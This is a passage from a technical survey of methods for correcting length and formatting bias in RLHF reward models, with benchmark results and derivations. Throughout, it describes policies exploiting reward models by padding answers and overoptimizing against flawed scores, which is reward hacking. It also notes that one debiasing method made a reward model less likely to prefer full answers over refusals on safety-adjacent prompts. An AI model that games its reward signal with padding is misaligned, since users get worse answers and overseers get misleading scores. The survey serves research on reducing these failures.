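| GRM, length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| GRM, LOWESS | 90.6% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX, raw | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, LOWESS | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

On RewardBench, three of the four corrections lowered accuracy where the right answer was longer and raised it where the right answer was shorter. The fourth, GRM with LOWESS, did the reverse, but both changes were small. The trade-off looks favourable for FsfairX, which lost less than two points and gained seven or eight.

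The results on RM-Bench are less favourable. A reward model indifferent to style should do about equally well on easy and hard comparisons. LOWESS brought GRM close to this, but FsfairX went from scoring 39 points higher on easy comparisons to scoring 20 points higher on hard ones. FsfairX's average over all comparisons was 71.3% both before and after, so the average alone doesn't show this reversal.

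The preference pairs that Shinoda and colleagues built for training policies show the same overshoot. The longer answer was preferred in 63% of pairs with FsfairX's raw scores, but in only 42% after the LOWESS correction. The correction assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, which would put the share near half, so it went too far even by its own assumption. A likely reason is that LOWESS fits one curve to answers from all prompts.

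### Partial and prompt-dependent corrections

One reply to these findings is to use the adjustable strength k that Huang and colleagues added to their correction. In the example, this gives

r − k · 0.3ℓ = q + (0.2 − 0.3k)ℓ

which equals the true reward at k = 2/3. In general the right strength is

k = b / (a + b)

or the undeserved share of the total slope. The best value that Huang and colleagues found on RewardBench, 1.4, would mean that true reward falls with length there, by about 0.29 points for every point of undeserved bonus, so the value may not suit other data. To choose k, a developer has to know how much of the slope is deserved, which takes either labelled comparisons or good prior knowledge of the application.

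A single k is not enough if the undeserved bonus is itself larger on some prompts than on others. The prompt-dependent method of Bu and colleagues handles this with three output layers on one network, which give a quality score, a length score and a weight that depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + weight(x) · length(x, y)

Training pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero and makes the length score follow length closely. The preference labels then determine how much weight length gets on each kind of prompt. In a test on Reddit questions about subjects such as baking and legal advice, the reward model relied more on length on subjects where human ratings rose more with length.

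The policy trained with this reward model wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the policy trained with the uncorrected one. GPT-4o preferred its answers in 37% of comparisons and the other policy's in 28%. Balanced data led to much shorter answers (125 tokens), which won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%.

The gain in reward model accuracy was less consistent. The prompt-dependent method beat the uncorrected reward model on a second dialogue dataset (65.1% against 63.4%) but not on Stack, the dataset of technical questions (59.1% against 60.7%). It was also slightly less accurate than the uncorrected model when Bu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-13B as the base model. In all four tests, it was more accurate than the two existing remedies.

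This approach requires retraining and preference labels for many kinds of prompt. It also relies on raters to value length correctly. If padding sways them on legal questions, the network will learn to give length a high weight there. Bu and colleagues check the method by its agreement with human ratings, and that check cannot reveal this mistake.

### Fitting on answers of equal quality

A third option is to estimate the length bonus only from answers that are equally good. If two answers have the same q, their scores can differ only because of the bonus and other errors, so the regression slope is b instead of a + b.

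*Unlocking the Critic* corrects for length in the scores of a network that predicts whether a maths solution is correct. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. The method measures how the score changes with length separately within the correct and the incorrect solutions, then subtracts only that change. This preserves the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions, even if incorrect ones tend to be longer. The fit used 512 solutions that a program had marked as right or wrong.

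Sorting solutions only into right and wrong, however, ignores other differences in quality. If longer correct solutions are also clearer, using the within-group slope to measure bias means counting their clarity as bias. This matters little when the developer only wants correct answers, but it would matter for an assistant that has to explain them. And for most open-ended requests, no program can sort the answers by quality.

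Developers can also construct the matched answers. Fein and colleagues, for instance, built their maths probe from padded and short versions of the same correct solution. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from verbosity. Whoever writes such pairs, human or model, must be able to change the length without changing the value of the content. The pairs also measure how the reward model responds to that writer's padding, which may differ from the padding that a policy learns.

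### Why a length-controlled metric cannot decide

As a test of these methods, the length-controlled win rate favors policies trained on length-corrected scores, because both the metric and the correction treat the effect of length as bias. The win rate is calculated with that effect set to zero. Suppose a policy's answers are 200 words longer than the baseline's, and each extra 100 words adds useful content worth 0.1 points. A judge with no length bias would prefer these answers with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. If the regression assigns this advantage to its length term, the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

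Shinoda and colleagues' results depend heavily on the choice of metric. When they used GRM's scores to train a Llama policy, adding the fixed length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the plain win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10 without adjusting for length, LOWESS lowered the rating in three of four cases, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. These unadjusted measures cannot settle the question either, because the judges may be biased towards long answers.

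Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids fitting a regression, but it still gives no credit for the extra information a longer answer can hold, which their own experiments had identified as the main reason longer answers win. The policies they tested gained less from DPO training on this metric than on AlpacaEval. The difference could come from a bias in AlpacaEval or from a real improvement that the new metric leaves out. Benchmarks with an answer key avoid the question, since padding cannot make a wrong answer right, but they also give no credit for a fuller explanation.

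## Whether a correction still holds after the policy has changed

Suppose a developer knows how much an answer's length should affect its score, and has fitted a correction that removes exactly the excess from the scores of the answers available at the time. Training the policy against the corrected scores then changes its answers, and the same correction may remove too much or too little from the scores of the new ones.

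The audit distribution is the set of answers used to measure a bias and to fit and test its correction. The policy-induced distribution is the set of answers the policy writes after optimization. Audit answers can differ from the policy's own even before training starts, because benchmarks such as RewardBench contain answers from many other language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy under PPO. That comparison tested whole reward models, but a correction tested only on a benchmark could also do well there and still lead to a weak policy.

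### Linear reliance

A regression coefficient looks like a property of the reward model, but it also depends on the answers in the regression. Lamparth and colleagues make this explicit with a quantity they call linear reliance. Let Φ be a column of measured features, such as length and stated confidence, and let μ be a distribution of prompts and answers. The linear reliance of the score r on these features is

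g(r; μ) = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ · E[Φr]

with both averages taken over μ. The result is one coefficient per feature, and together they give the best linear approximation to the score on those answers. If the only features are length ℓ and a constant, the coefficient for length is the ordinary regression slope, Cov(ℓ, r) / Var(ℓ).

To correct for feature i, the developer subtracts its estimated contribution:

r′ = r − gᵢ(r; audit) · φᵢ

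Linear reliance is additive, so the reliance of r′ is the reliance of r minus that of the subtracted term. The feature φᵢ has a reliance of 1 on itself and 0 on the other features, because E[Φφᵢ] is simply column i of the matrix E[ΦΦᵀ]. On the audit distribution this gives

gᵢ(r′; audit) = gᵢ(r; audit) − gᵢ(r; audit) = 0

and leaves the other coefficients as they were. On the policy's new answers it gives

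gᵢ(r′; policy) = gᵢ(r; policy) − gᵢ(r; audit)

which is zero only if the reward model relies on the feature equally in both sets of answers. Measuring the reliance on the audit distribution after the correction therefore reveals nothing about how the correction will hold up, since the answer is zero by construction.

The correction cannot drift if the score is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features, because the regression then recovers the same weights from any set of answers in which the features vary independently enough to tell apart. Lamparth and colleagues note that real reward models are not linear in any manageable list of features. As a result, two developers who start from the same reward model but use different audit sets will subtract different amounts, and one correction may improve the policy while the other makes it worse.

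### Answers longer than those in the fit

The relation between length and score may be different for short and long answers. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points per 100 words up to 400 words and nothing after that. A developer fits a straight line to answers below 400 words, finds the slope of 0.3, and applies it at every length.

| Length in words | Actual bonus | Amount subtracted | Bonus left | Bonus left at half strength |
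|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.2 | 0 |

The correction fully removes the length bias on the data it was fitted to. Between 400 and 800 words, however, the raw score does not depend on length, and the correction still subtracts 0.3 points per 100 words. An 800-word answer therefore has to be 1.2 points better than a 400-word one to get the same corrected score. Halving the correction makes it exact at 800 words but wrong at 400, so no single strength works across the whole range.

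The correction can also subtract too little. If the bonus rose to 0.5 points per 100 words beyond 400, an 800-word answer would get a bonus of 3.2 points. The line would still subtract 2.4, leaving 0.8 points that the policy could gain by padding.

Locally weighted regression (LOWESS) can follow a bend like this if the data include it. For answers longer than any in the fit, the developer has to decide how to continue the curve. Extending the last local line leads to the errors just described, while holding the curve flat leaves any further length bonus uncorrected. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem because they fitted each curve to all the answers they then corrected.

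A good correction also makes extrapolation less likely, because it removes one reason for the policy to write longer answers. The risk is greater when answers grow for another reason, such as when the reward model also gives higher scores to lists or repeated caveats.

### A changed link between length and other features

A regression on length alone attributes to length the effects of everything that tends to come with it. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 words and 0.2 points per header, and the audit answers have one more header for every 100 words. If quality is unrelated to length, the regression finds a slope of

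0.1 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.3

per 100 words. If the policy later learns to write two headers per 100 words, the slope becomes 0.5, and the old correction leaves 0.2 in place. If it gives up headers and writes plain paragraphs, the slope becomes 0.1 and the old correction penalizes length by 0.2. The reward model has not changed in either case.

Adding headers to the regression solves the problem in this example, because the separate coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 hold for every mix of headers and length. In practice, a developer can include only the features that someone has thought of. Some relations between features also can't be kept constant. Lamparth and colleagues point out that an answer's length limits how many exclamation marks it can contain, and length limits headers and bullet points in the same way. A policy that moves from long answers to very short ones will change the relation between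 these counts and length.

Removing length's own coefficient does not keep answers from growing, either. Lamparth and colleagues work this out for normally distributed features and a linear score. Measure each feature in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Let the score add *a* points per unit of length and *b* per unit of confidence, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. With a KL penalty of weight λ, and with the score's other features uncorrelated with length, the policy's average length rises by

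(a + ρb) / λ before the correction and ρb / λ after it.

With a = 0.6, b = 0.4, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the increase falls from 1.6 standard deviations to 0.4. The remaining growth comes from confident answers, which also tend to be long. A regression on length alone would subtract a + ρb and stop this growth, but ρ depends on the particular answers. The developer has to choose between a stable coefficient that leaves some growth and one that stops the growth only while ρ stays the same.

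### Pooled answers and answers to the same prompt

Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, and reinforcement learning also depends only on score differences within a prompt. A regression that pools all prompts measures something else. If s is the share of the variance in length that lies between prompts, then

pooled slope = s · (slope between prompts) + (1 − s) · (slope within prompts)

The slope between prompts measures how much average score rises with average answer length from one prompt to another. Suppose it is 0.5 points per 100 words, the slope within prompts is 0.1, and half the variance in answer length lies between prompts. The pooled slope is then 0.3. Using it to correct the scores leaves a slope of −0.2 within each prompt, so a slight preference for longer answers becomes a stronger preference for shorter ones.

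This error is present from the first step of training, before the policy has changed, and it can grow or shrink later. For example, if the policy settles on much the same length for every prompt, s falls and the pooled slope moves towards the slope within prompts.

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores also affects the slope between prompts, and therefore the size of a pooled correction. Lamparth and colleagues remove these constants by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and features before the regression. This requires several answers per prompt, and it doesn't correct for nonlinear relationships or missing features.

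### The re-test with best-of-n selection

Lamparth and colleagues retested the LOWESS correction and Fein and colleagues' linear probe. They used five reward models, four of them recent and strong, and selected answers by best-of-n on AlpacaEval instructions and GSM8K maths problems.

On AlpacaEval, LOWESS reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, in line with Fein and colleagues' own comparison. But among answers to the same prompt, all four recent reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five reward models had positive correlations within prompts after the correction, and those of the four recent models were stronger than before.

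The same reward models came to score short answers higher on one dataset and long ones higher on the other, which suggests the data is the cause. The formula for the pooled slope may explain why. If instructions that call for long answers also tend to receive high scores, the pooled slope is too steep and LOWESS subtracts too much. Hard maths problems tend to have long solutions that score low. That would make the pooled slope negative, and subtracting a negative slope adds a bonus for length.

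The effect on the selected answers was mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected baseline in two cases and rose above it in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. Two of the losses were larger than sampling noise would explain. The linear probe did better, improving the results for four of the five reward models, possibly in part because Fein and colleagues built it from answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's constant cancelled.

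Three of the five people who ran the re-test had also helped develop the probe, so an independent replication would be useful. The re-test shows clearly that a pooled correction can fail within prompts, but it provides little evidence about what happens after thousands of training steps. It used best-of-n, which chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes, and this limits how far answer lengths can move beyond those used to fit the correction.

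### Evidence from trained policies

In their preference-training experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve once, on the starting policy's answers, and never used it to score a trained policy's answers. The experiment therefore does not test whether the correction still holds after the policy has changed.

Two reinforcement learning experiments are more informative, because the reward had to score new answers throughout training. Liu and colleagues edited the reward model's last layer, and training then produced answers that were shorter than those from the original reward and rated as good or better. Lamparth and colleagues used a fixed length penalty, which also shortened answers as intended. A correction can therefore keep its effect on length during training, but neither result shows that the amount subtracted was still correct when training ended.

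Most published studies offer even less evidence on whether a correction still holds after the policy has changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of bias corrections and related methods, and 13 of them did not measure true reward after optimization.

Subtracting a feature's contribution also changes the spread of the scores, which makes it harder to compare policies trained with and without the correction. If length accounts for 36% of the variance in score, removing it reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 times its previous value, and the same KL penalty then restrains the policy as if its weight were 1.25 times as large. The policy may exploit the reward model less only because it has changed less during training. The spread can also increase if the feature's contribution had been offsetting that of others. Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the corrected scores to their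 original spread, which separates the effect of the correction from that of the changed spread. This is not enough when the training program itself rescales every batch of scores, as many PPO programs do.

### Refitting during training

If the answers change, the obvious response is to refit the correction. This takes very little compute, and reinforcement learning already scores every new answer, so a regression on length needs no extra data. A fit within prompts needs several answers to each prompt, which some training methods generate anyway. Refitting takes more work when the correction depends on answers of known quality, because someone or something has to judge the new ones.

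Precision is harder to maintain. The standard error of a regression slope is approximately

(spread of the scores around the line) / (spread of the lengths · √n)

With 1,000 answers, scores that vary around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 1 point, and lengths with a standard deviation of 200 words, the standard error of the slope is 0.016 points per 100 words. If training has narrowed the standard deviation of the lengths to 20 words, the standard error rises to 0.16, more than half of a true slope of 0.3. Restoring the old precision would take 100 times as many answers. An error in the slope hardly matters among answers of such similar length, but it can make the corrected scores misleading as soon as the policy produces longer ones. Mixing in answers from earlier in training keeps the range of lengths wide, but the estimate then averages in an older relation between length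 and score that may no longer hold.

Frequent refitting also changes what the policy can learn. Shapira and colleagues showed that weak optimization shifts the average of a feature in proportion to its covariance with the score. Refitting the regression within prompts sets this covariance to zero for length, so to a first approximation average length stops changing, whether or not longer answers would be better. Refitting also does not undo earlier growth in length. In the example where the bonus is flat beyond 400 words, refitting on a policy that already writes 600 to 800 words would give a slope of zero, and the corrected score would not favor a return to shorter answers.

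Each new fit also changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. PPO uses a second network, the value network, to predict the reward an answer will receive, and its predictions become less accurate whenever the reward changes. A small adjustment to the length curve should disturb training less than replacing the reward model, but it involves the same trade-off. Frequent updates keep the correction better matched to the current policy but give the policy less time to learn from each version of the reward.

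Huang et al., Fein et al. and Shinoda et al. all fitted their length corrections once, so their results do not show whether refitting would help. The closest evidence is from an experiment that repeatedly retrained the whole reward model.

### Reweighting the reward model's training data

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) adapts the reward model to the changing policy without collecting new labels. A reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly can only approximate it, and ordinary training finds the best approximation for the starting policy's answers. Even unlimited data from that policy would not make it the best approximation for the changed policy's answers. A straight line fitted to a curved length bonus fails for the same reason.

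Their remedy gives each preference pair a weight that reflects how likely the current policy π is to write its two answers, compared with the starting policy π₀:

w = [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to produce each answer in a pair, the pair counts nine times as much. Training on the weighted pairs is equivalent, on average, to training on pairs from the current policy, as long as the annotators' preference between any two answers stays the same. To compute the weights, the developer must be able to calculate the starting policy's probability for every answer in the data.

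The weights become extreme for long texts because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. If every token in two 100-token answers has become 5% more likely, the pair gets a weight of about 17,000, and a few such pairs can dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest possible weight, so a maximum weight of 10 requires roughly 100 times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

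In their language experiments, they therefore capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. No pair could then have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would still keep about 90% of its weight. This makes training stable but leaves the data close to unweighted.

They trained the policy in three stages of 100,000 samples and retrained the reward model with new weights before the second and third. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the training pairs and later to measure how often the policy's answers beat reference answers.

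| Task and policy | Win rate, standard training | Win rate, reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Instructions, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and about three points on instructions. In another run, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both labelling and judging, and the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. For the smallest Pythia policy, the full procedure took 653 minutes on eight processors, compared with 549 minutes for standard training.

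It is less clear whether the weights produced these gains, because the procedure also changes the KL penalty, which after each stage measures distance from the latest policy rather than from the starting one. In a comparison with one run per method, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, the new KL penalty alone raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came without retraining the reward model. The remaining four points are not much larger than the variation between runs, which for standard training was a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three runs. Results also showed no clear trend across exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, although every version beat standard training.

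The better evidence for the weights comes from a small artificial problem in which the policy chooses two numbers. Ackermann and colleagues used the weights there without flattening them, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while standard training stopped improving early.

Changing the reward too often also worsened results in the experiments. Retraining after every 100,000 samples gave a better final gold score than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000, and retraining after every 10,000 did much worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value network is responsible, since they reset it at each stage and it then predicted poorly for roughly the first 20,000 samples.

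These results provide limited evidence about length bias. The reference answers in the instruction task had at most 106 tokens, and summaries are short too, so the policies had little room to pad. The labels also came from a gold model, so they could not contain an undeserved preference for length. With human labels, reweighting can reduce errors on unfamiliar answers, but it can't reduce a preference that the annotators express. If they favor padding in the kind of answer the policy now writes, giving those pairs more weight strengthens that preference in the reward model.

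## What new labels, verifiers and retraining can add

Post-hoc calibration and ensembles remove different parts of the error, so a developer can use both. The remaining error is shared by all the ensemble members, and nobody has identified it. A developer cannot distinguish it from true reward using the members' scores alone, so reducing it requires other information, such as new labels, a program that checks answers, or pairs of answers known to be equally good.

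### Correcting every member before averaging

Split the shared error c into a part that comes from a named feature, such as length, and a remainder c′ from features nobody has named. If the correction removes the named part exactly, the error of the ensemble's mean score is

c′ + (u₁ + … + u_J) / J

Suppose length accounts for 30% of each member's error variance, unnamed shared errors for 20%, and individual errors for 50%, and that the three parts are independent.

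| | Error variance, raw scores | Error variance, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Mean of five | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mean of very many | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The correction also makes the ensemble more useful, because the errors that remain overlap less. Their correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.29, so averaging five members reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging 2.3 independent ones, up from 1.7. But adding members can't bring that variance below 0.2, because the members still share some error. The unexplained lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found are part of this shared error, since there was no reason to suspect them from the human labels.

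If the ensemble averages its members' scores, correcting each member gives the same result as correcting only the average, as long as the correction is an ordinary regression on the same answers. If the ensemble uses the minimum score or penalizes disagreement, each member needs its own correction. Otherwise, the members' scores for long answers will differ simply because the members reward length to different degrees.

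A wrong correction adds an error that all ensemble members share. If the regression removes credit that longer answers deserve, it does so in every member's scores, so averaging them does not restore it.

Afrin and Shihab's comparison of selection rules does not test this combination, because none of their six rules subtracts a named bias from the members' scores. The gains in the table are therefore predicted from the algebra, not measured.

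### Two outside measures of quality

To find out how large the shared error is, a developer has to compare the ensemble with some outside stand-in for the true reward, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Noise in a single anchor looks like a shared error, but it cancels if the developer has two anchors with independent noise η₁ and η₂:

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the variance of the anchor's noise increased from 0 to 1. The estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

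Afrin and Shihab compared two real anchors, reward models built on Llama and Mistral, on answers from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If the errors of two anchors are independent of each other and unrelated to true reward, the covariance of their scores equals the variance of true reward, which cannot be negative. The negative correlation on open-ended prompts therefore suggests that the method's assumptions fail on the prompts where a developer would most need the method.

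A program that checks answers is a much better anchor, but it only works for some tasks and some policies. On GSM8K, it showed that the Llama model ranked a correct solution first on 73% of the problems that had at least one, the Mistral model on 66%, and an ensemble of DeBERTa models on 62%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, none of the policy's answers passed the tests, so the program gave them all the same mark and couldn't show which were better.

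Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guarantee, a limit that the error of the selected answer exceeds only with a small, stated probability. They used GSM8K, with the program as one anchor and the Llama reward model as the other, and took two solutions to each of 80 problems. The median estimate of the error variance was 0.017. To allow for chance in so small a sample, the method has to add

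4 · √(log 40 / (2 · 80)) ≈ 0.61

which is 36 times the estimate itself. In all 855 combinations of reward models, aggregation rule and n, the resulting limit was no lower than the largest error the scale allows, so the guarantee was correct but said nothing. The added term shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, and reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

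Even that would not be enough for a useful limit at n = 32. The formula for the limit has a second term that guards against rare, very large errors,

(2/3) · log(32 / 0.025) ≈ 4.8

whereas no error on this scale can exceed 2. A tighter version of the formula still gives about 2.9 at the median variance. A developer with a checking program would do better to use it to select or reward answers directly.

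### Fresh labels on the current policy's answers

When no program can check the answers, people can judge them instead. In iterated RLHF, the current policy generates new pairs of answers, raters label them, and the developer retrains the reward model and then the policy. The new labels give the reward model examples of the long or list-like answers that it previously had to score by extrapolation.

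Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds in a setup close to Coste and colleagues'. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of its answers, and a reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the labels. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

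Training on the labels from all rounds worked best. This quadruples the amount of data, which reduces overoptimization by itself. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the first-round model, so the newer answers seem to help even without the extra data.

Wolf and colleagues also averaged the reward models from successive rounds. With the smallest models, this was not significantly better than using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either the mean or the minimum of their scores did nearly as well by the fourth round as training on all the labels. Unlike the members of most ensembles, these reward models had been trained on different answers.

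New labels did not repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Restarting from the initial policy each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy had learned.

The labels were correct by definition, as in the other gold-model experiments. New labels from human raters who favour padding would still reflect that preference.

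Using raters with different biases may help. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat each rater's judgement as a weighted sum of hidden properties of an answer. They prove that, under some further conditions, one can recover the properties that all raters respond to. This excludes length and formatting if length sways only one rater and formatting only another. It can't exclude a length bias that every rater shares, because nothing in the labels distinguishes length from a real merit in that case.

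The proof also requires every rater to respond to every genuine merit. If one rater cannot tell whether code runs, the method would remove correctness along with the biases. Ng and colleagues tested only a simpler version, in which the developer supplies a measure of the spurious feature, so their result on using differences between raters remains theoretical.

### Reweighting the preference pairs

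Collecting new labels is expensive, and several groups have instead retrained reward models on data they already had. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, change how much each preference pair counts. They first train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data well. If the versions that do better on a particular training pair also tend to do worse on some benchmark, giving that pair more weight should make the retrained model worse on that benchmark. Their measure of this is the susceptibility

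χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

taken over the sampled versions. A positive value means that more weight on the pair raises the benchmark loss.

The developer then specifies how the benchmark losses should change, and the method solves for the smallest changes in the training pairs' weights that should produce those losses. Wang and colleagues asked for a higher loss on the easy comparisons of RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer, and a lower loss on the hard ones. They retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 reweighted pairs. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. A second version set separate targets for each of five kinds of task.

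| Accuracy | Original weights | Targets by difficulty | Targets by difficulty and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

In the first version, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 points on easy ones. On chat prompts, the two accuracies became nearly equal, at about 66%, as they should for a model that ignores style. On programming tasks, neither accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points.

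The worst side effect was on prompts that touch on safety but deserve an answer. When the helpful answer had the better style, accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Such pairs teach a reward model to prefer full answers to refusals, and a method that reduces the preference for long answers can easily weaken that lesson too. Because each weight belongs to a specific pair, the researchers could find this cause and confirm it with another training run.

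This method doesn't require anyone to name a feature, but it does need a benchmark on which the bias shows. RM-Bench was built with length and formatting in mind. The researchers used it both to set the weights and to test the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their targets, so neither test is fully independent.

### Penalizing information about the bias

Another approach changes the training loss. *Debiasing via Information optimization for RMs* (DIR), the method proposed in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Unlike a correlation, it also captures relationships that are not straight lines. The aim is to maximize

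I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; bias label)

where the bias label records, for instance, whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The second quantity is hard to calculate, so a small classifier tries to guess the label from the difference between the two answers' activations in the last layer. The reward model then trains on the usual preference loss plus a penalty that grows with how much the classifier can learn.

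On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, but the policies still improved. After PPO from Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following was 66.2% with this reward model, 63.3% with a public reward model trained on the same preference dataset, and 61.4% with the fixed length penalty. The policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for the prompt-dependent method of Bu and colleagues. Since the correlation changed so little, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing length bias.

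The method reduced formatting bias more. After training on data with deliberately mislabelled pairs, a standard reward model preferred an answer in bold to the same answer in plain text 89.0% of the time, and the penalty reduced this to 51.2%. The method also improved accuracy on a sycophancy test, but the bias in that test was a fixed opening phrase, "Yes, you are right.", which is far easier to detect than agreement with a user's particular mistake.

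A bias label records which answer is longer but not whether the extra length is useful, so it adds no information about quality. A penalty that is too strong can therefore remove credit an answer deserves, as a regression can.

### Training on ties

Ties add information about quality. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in a spurious feature, such as padding. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same group's earlier finding that a policy trained with DPO can rely on spurious features no matter how many ordinary preference pairs it is trained on.

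There are two routes to this reliance. The preferred answers may simply have more of the feature. Or differences in the feature may go along with differences in quality, so that the feature gets some of the credit. Ties close both routes, because the two answers do not differ in quality and each wins half the time. If the model's score margin between them is m, the average loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

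The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the score difference m is 0, and rises to 1.13 when m = 2, so training on ties pushes the two scores together. For policies whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the earlier work proves that adding ties reduces reliance on spurious features.

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. Moya and colleagues therefore train on the original pairs first and then select the ties with the largest score gaps, which requires only scoring the ties. In experiments with models up to the size of large language models, their selection methods reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every tie against the style that the data favour. This cancels the style's average advantage but not the credit it gets from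 being correlated with quality.

Ties depend on the quality of the rewriting that produces them, as do the matched answers used to estimate a length bias. If a rewrite drops a useful caveat, labelling the two answers a tie would train the model to give the caveat no credit.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer must supply | Extra work | Evidence from trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
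| Fresh labels | New judgements in every round | Repeated labelling and retraining of both models | PPO, with a gold model as the rater |
| Reweighting by susceptibility | A benchmark that exposes the bias | Sampling around the trained model and a second training run | Main results are on ready-made answers |
| Information penalty | A bias label for every pair | A small classifier during training | PPO and DPO, with benchmarks and a model as judge |
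| Ties | Rewrites that change only the named feature | Extra pairs, and a first training run if selecting them | DPO, measured by reliance on the feature |

Only new labels can correct a bias that nobody has named or built a benchmark for, and only if the raters do not share it. New labels are also the most expensive option, and the other methods become even cheaper when developers can reuse their results. The weights that Wang and colleagues computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also reduced bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions and, to a lesser extent, in a Llama model.

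Retraining does not always improve a reward model much more than editing it after training. The sparse-autoencoder method of Sun and colleagues gained up to 13.2 points on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, using features chosen from RM-Bench itself. Reweighting gained a similar 14.2 points, but on a different reward model.
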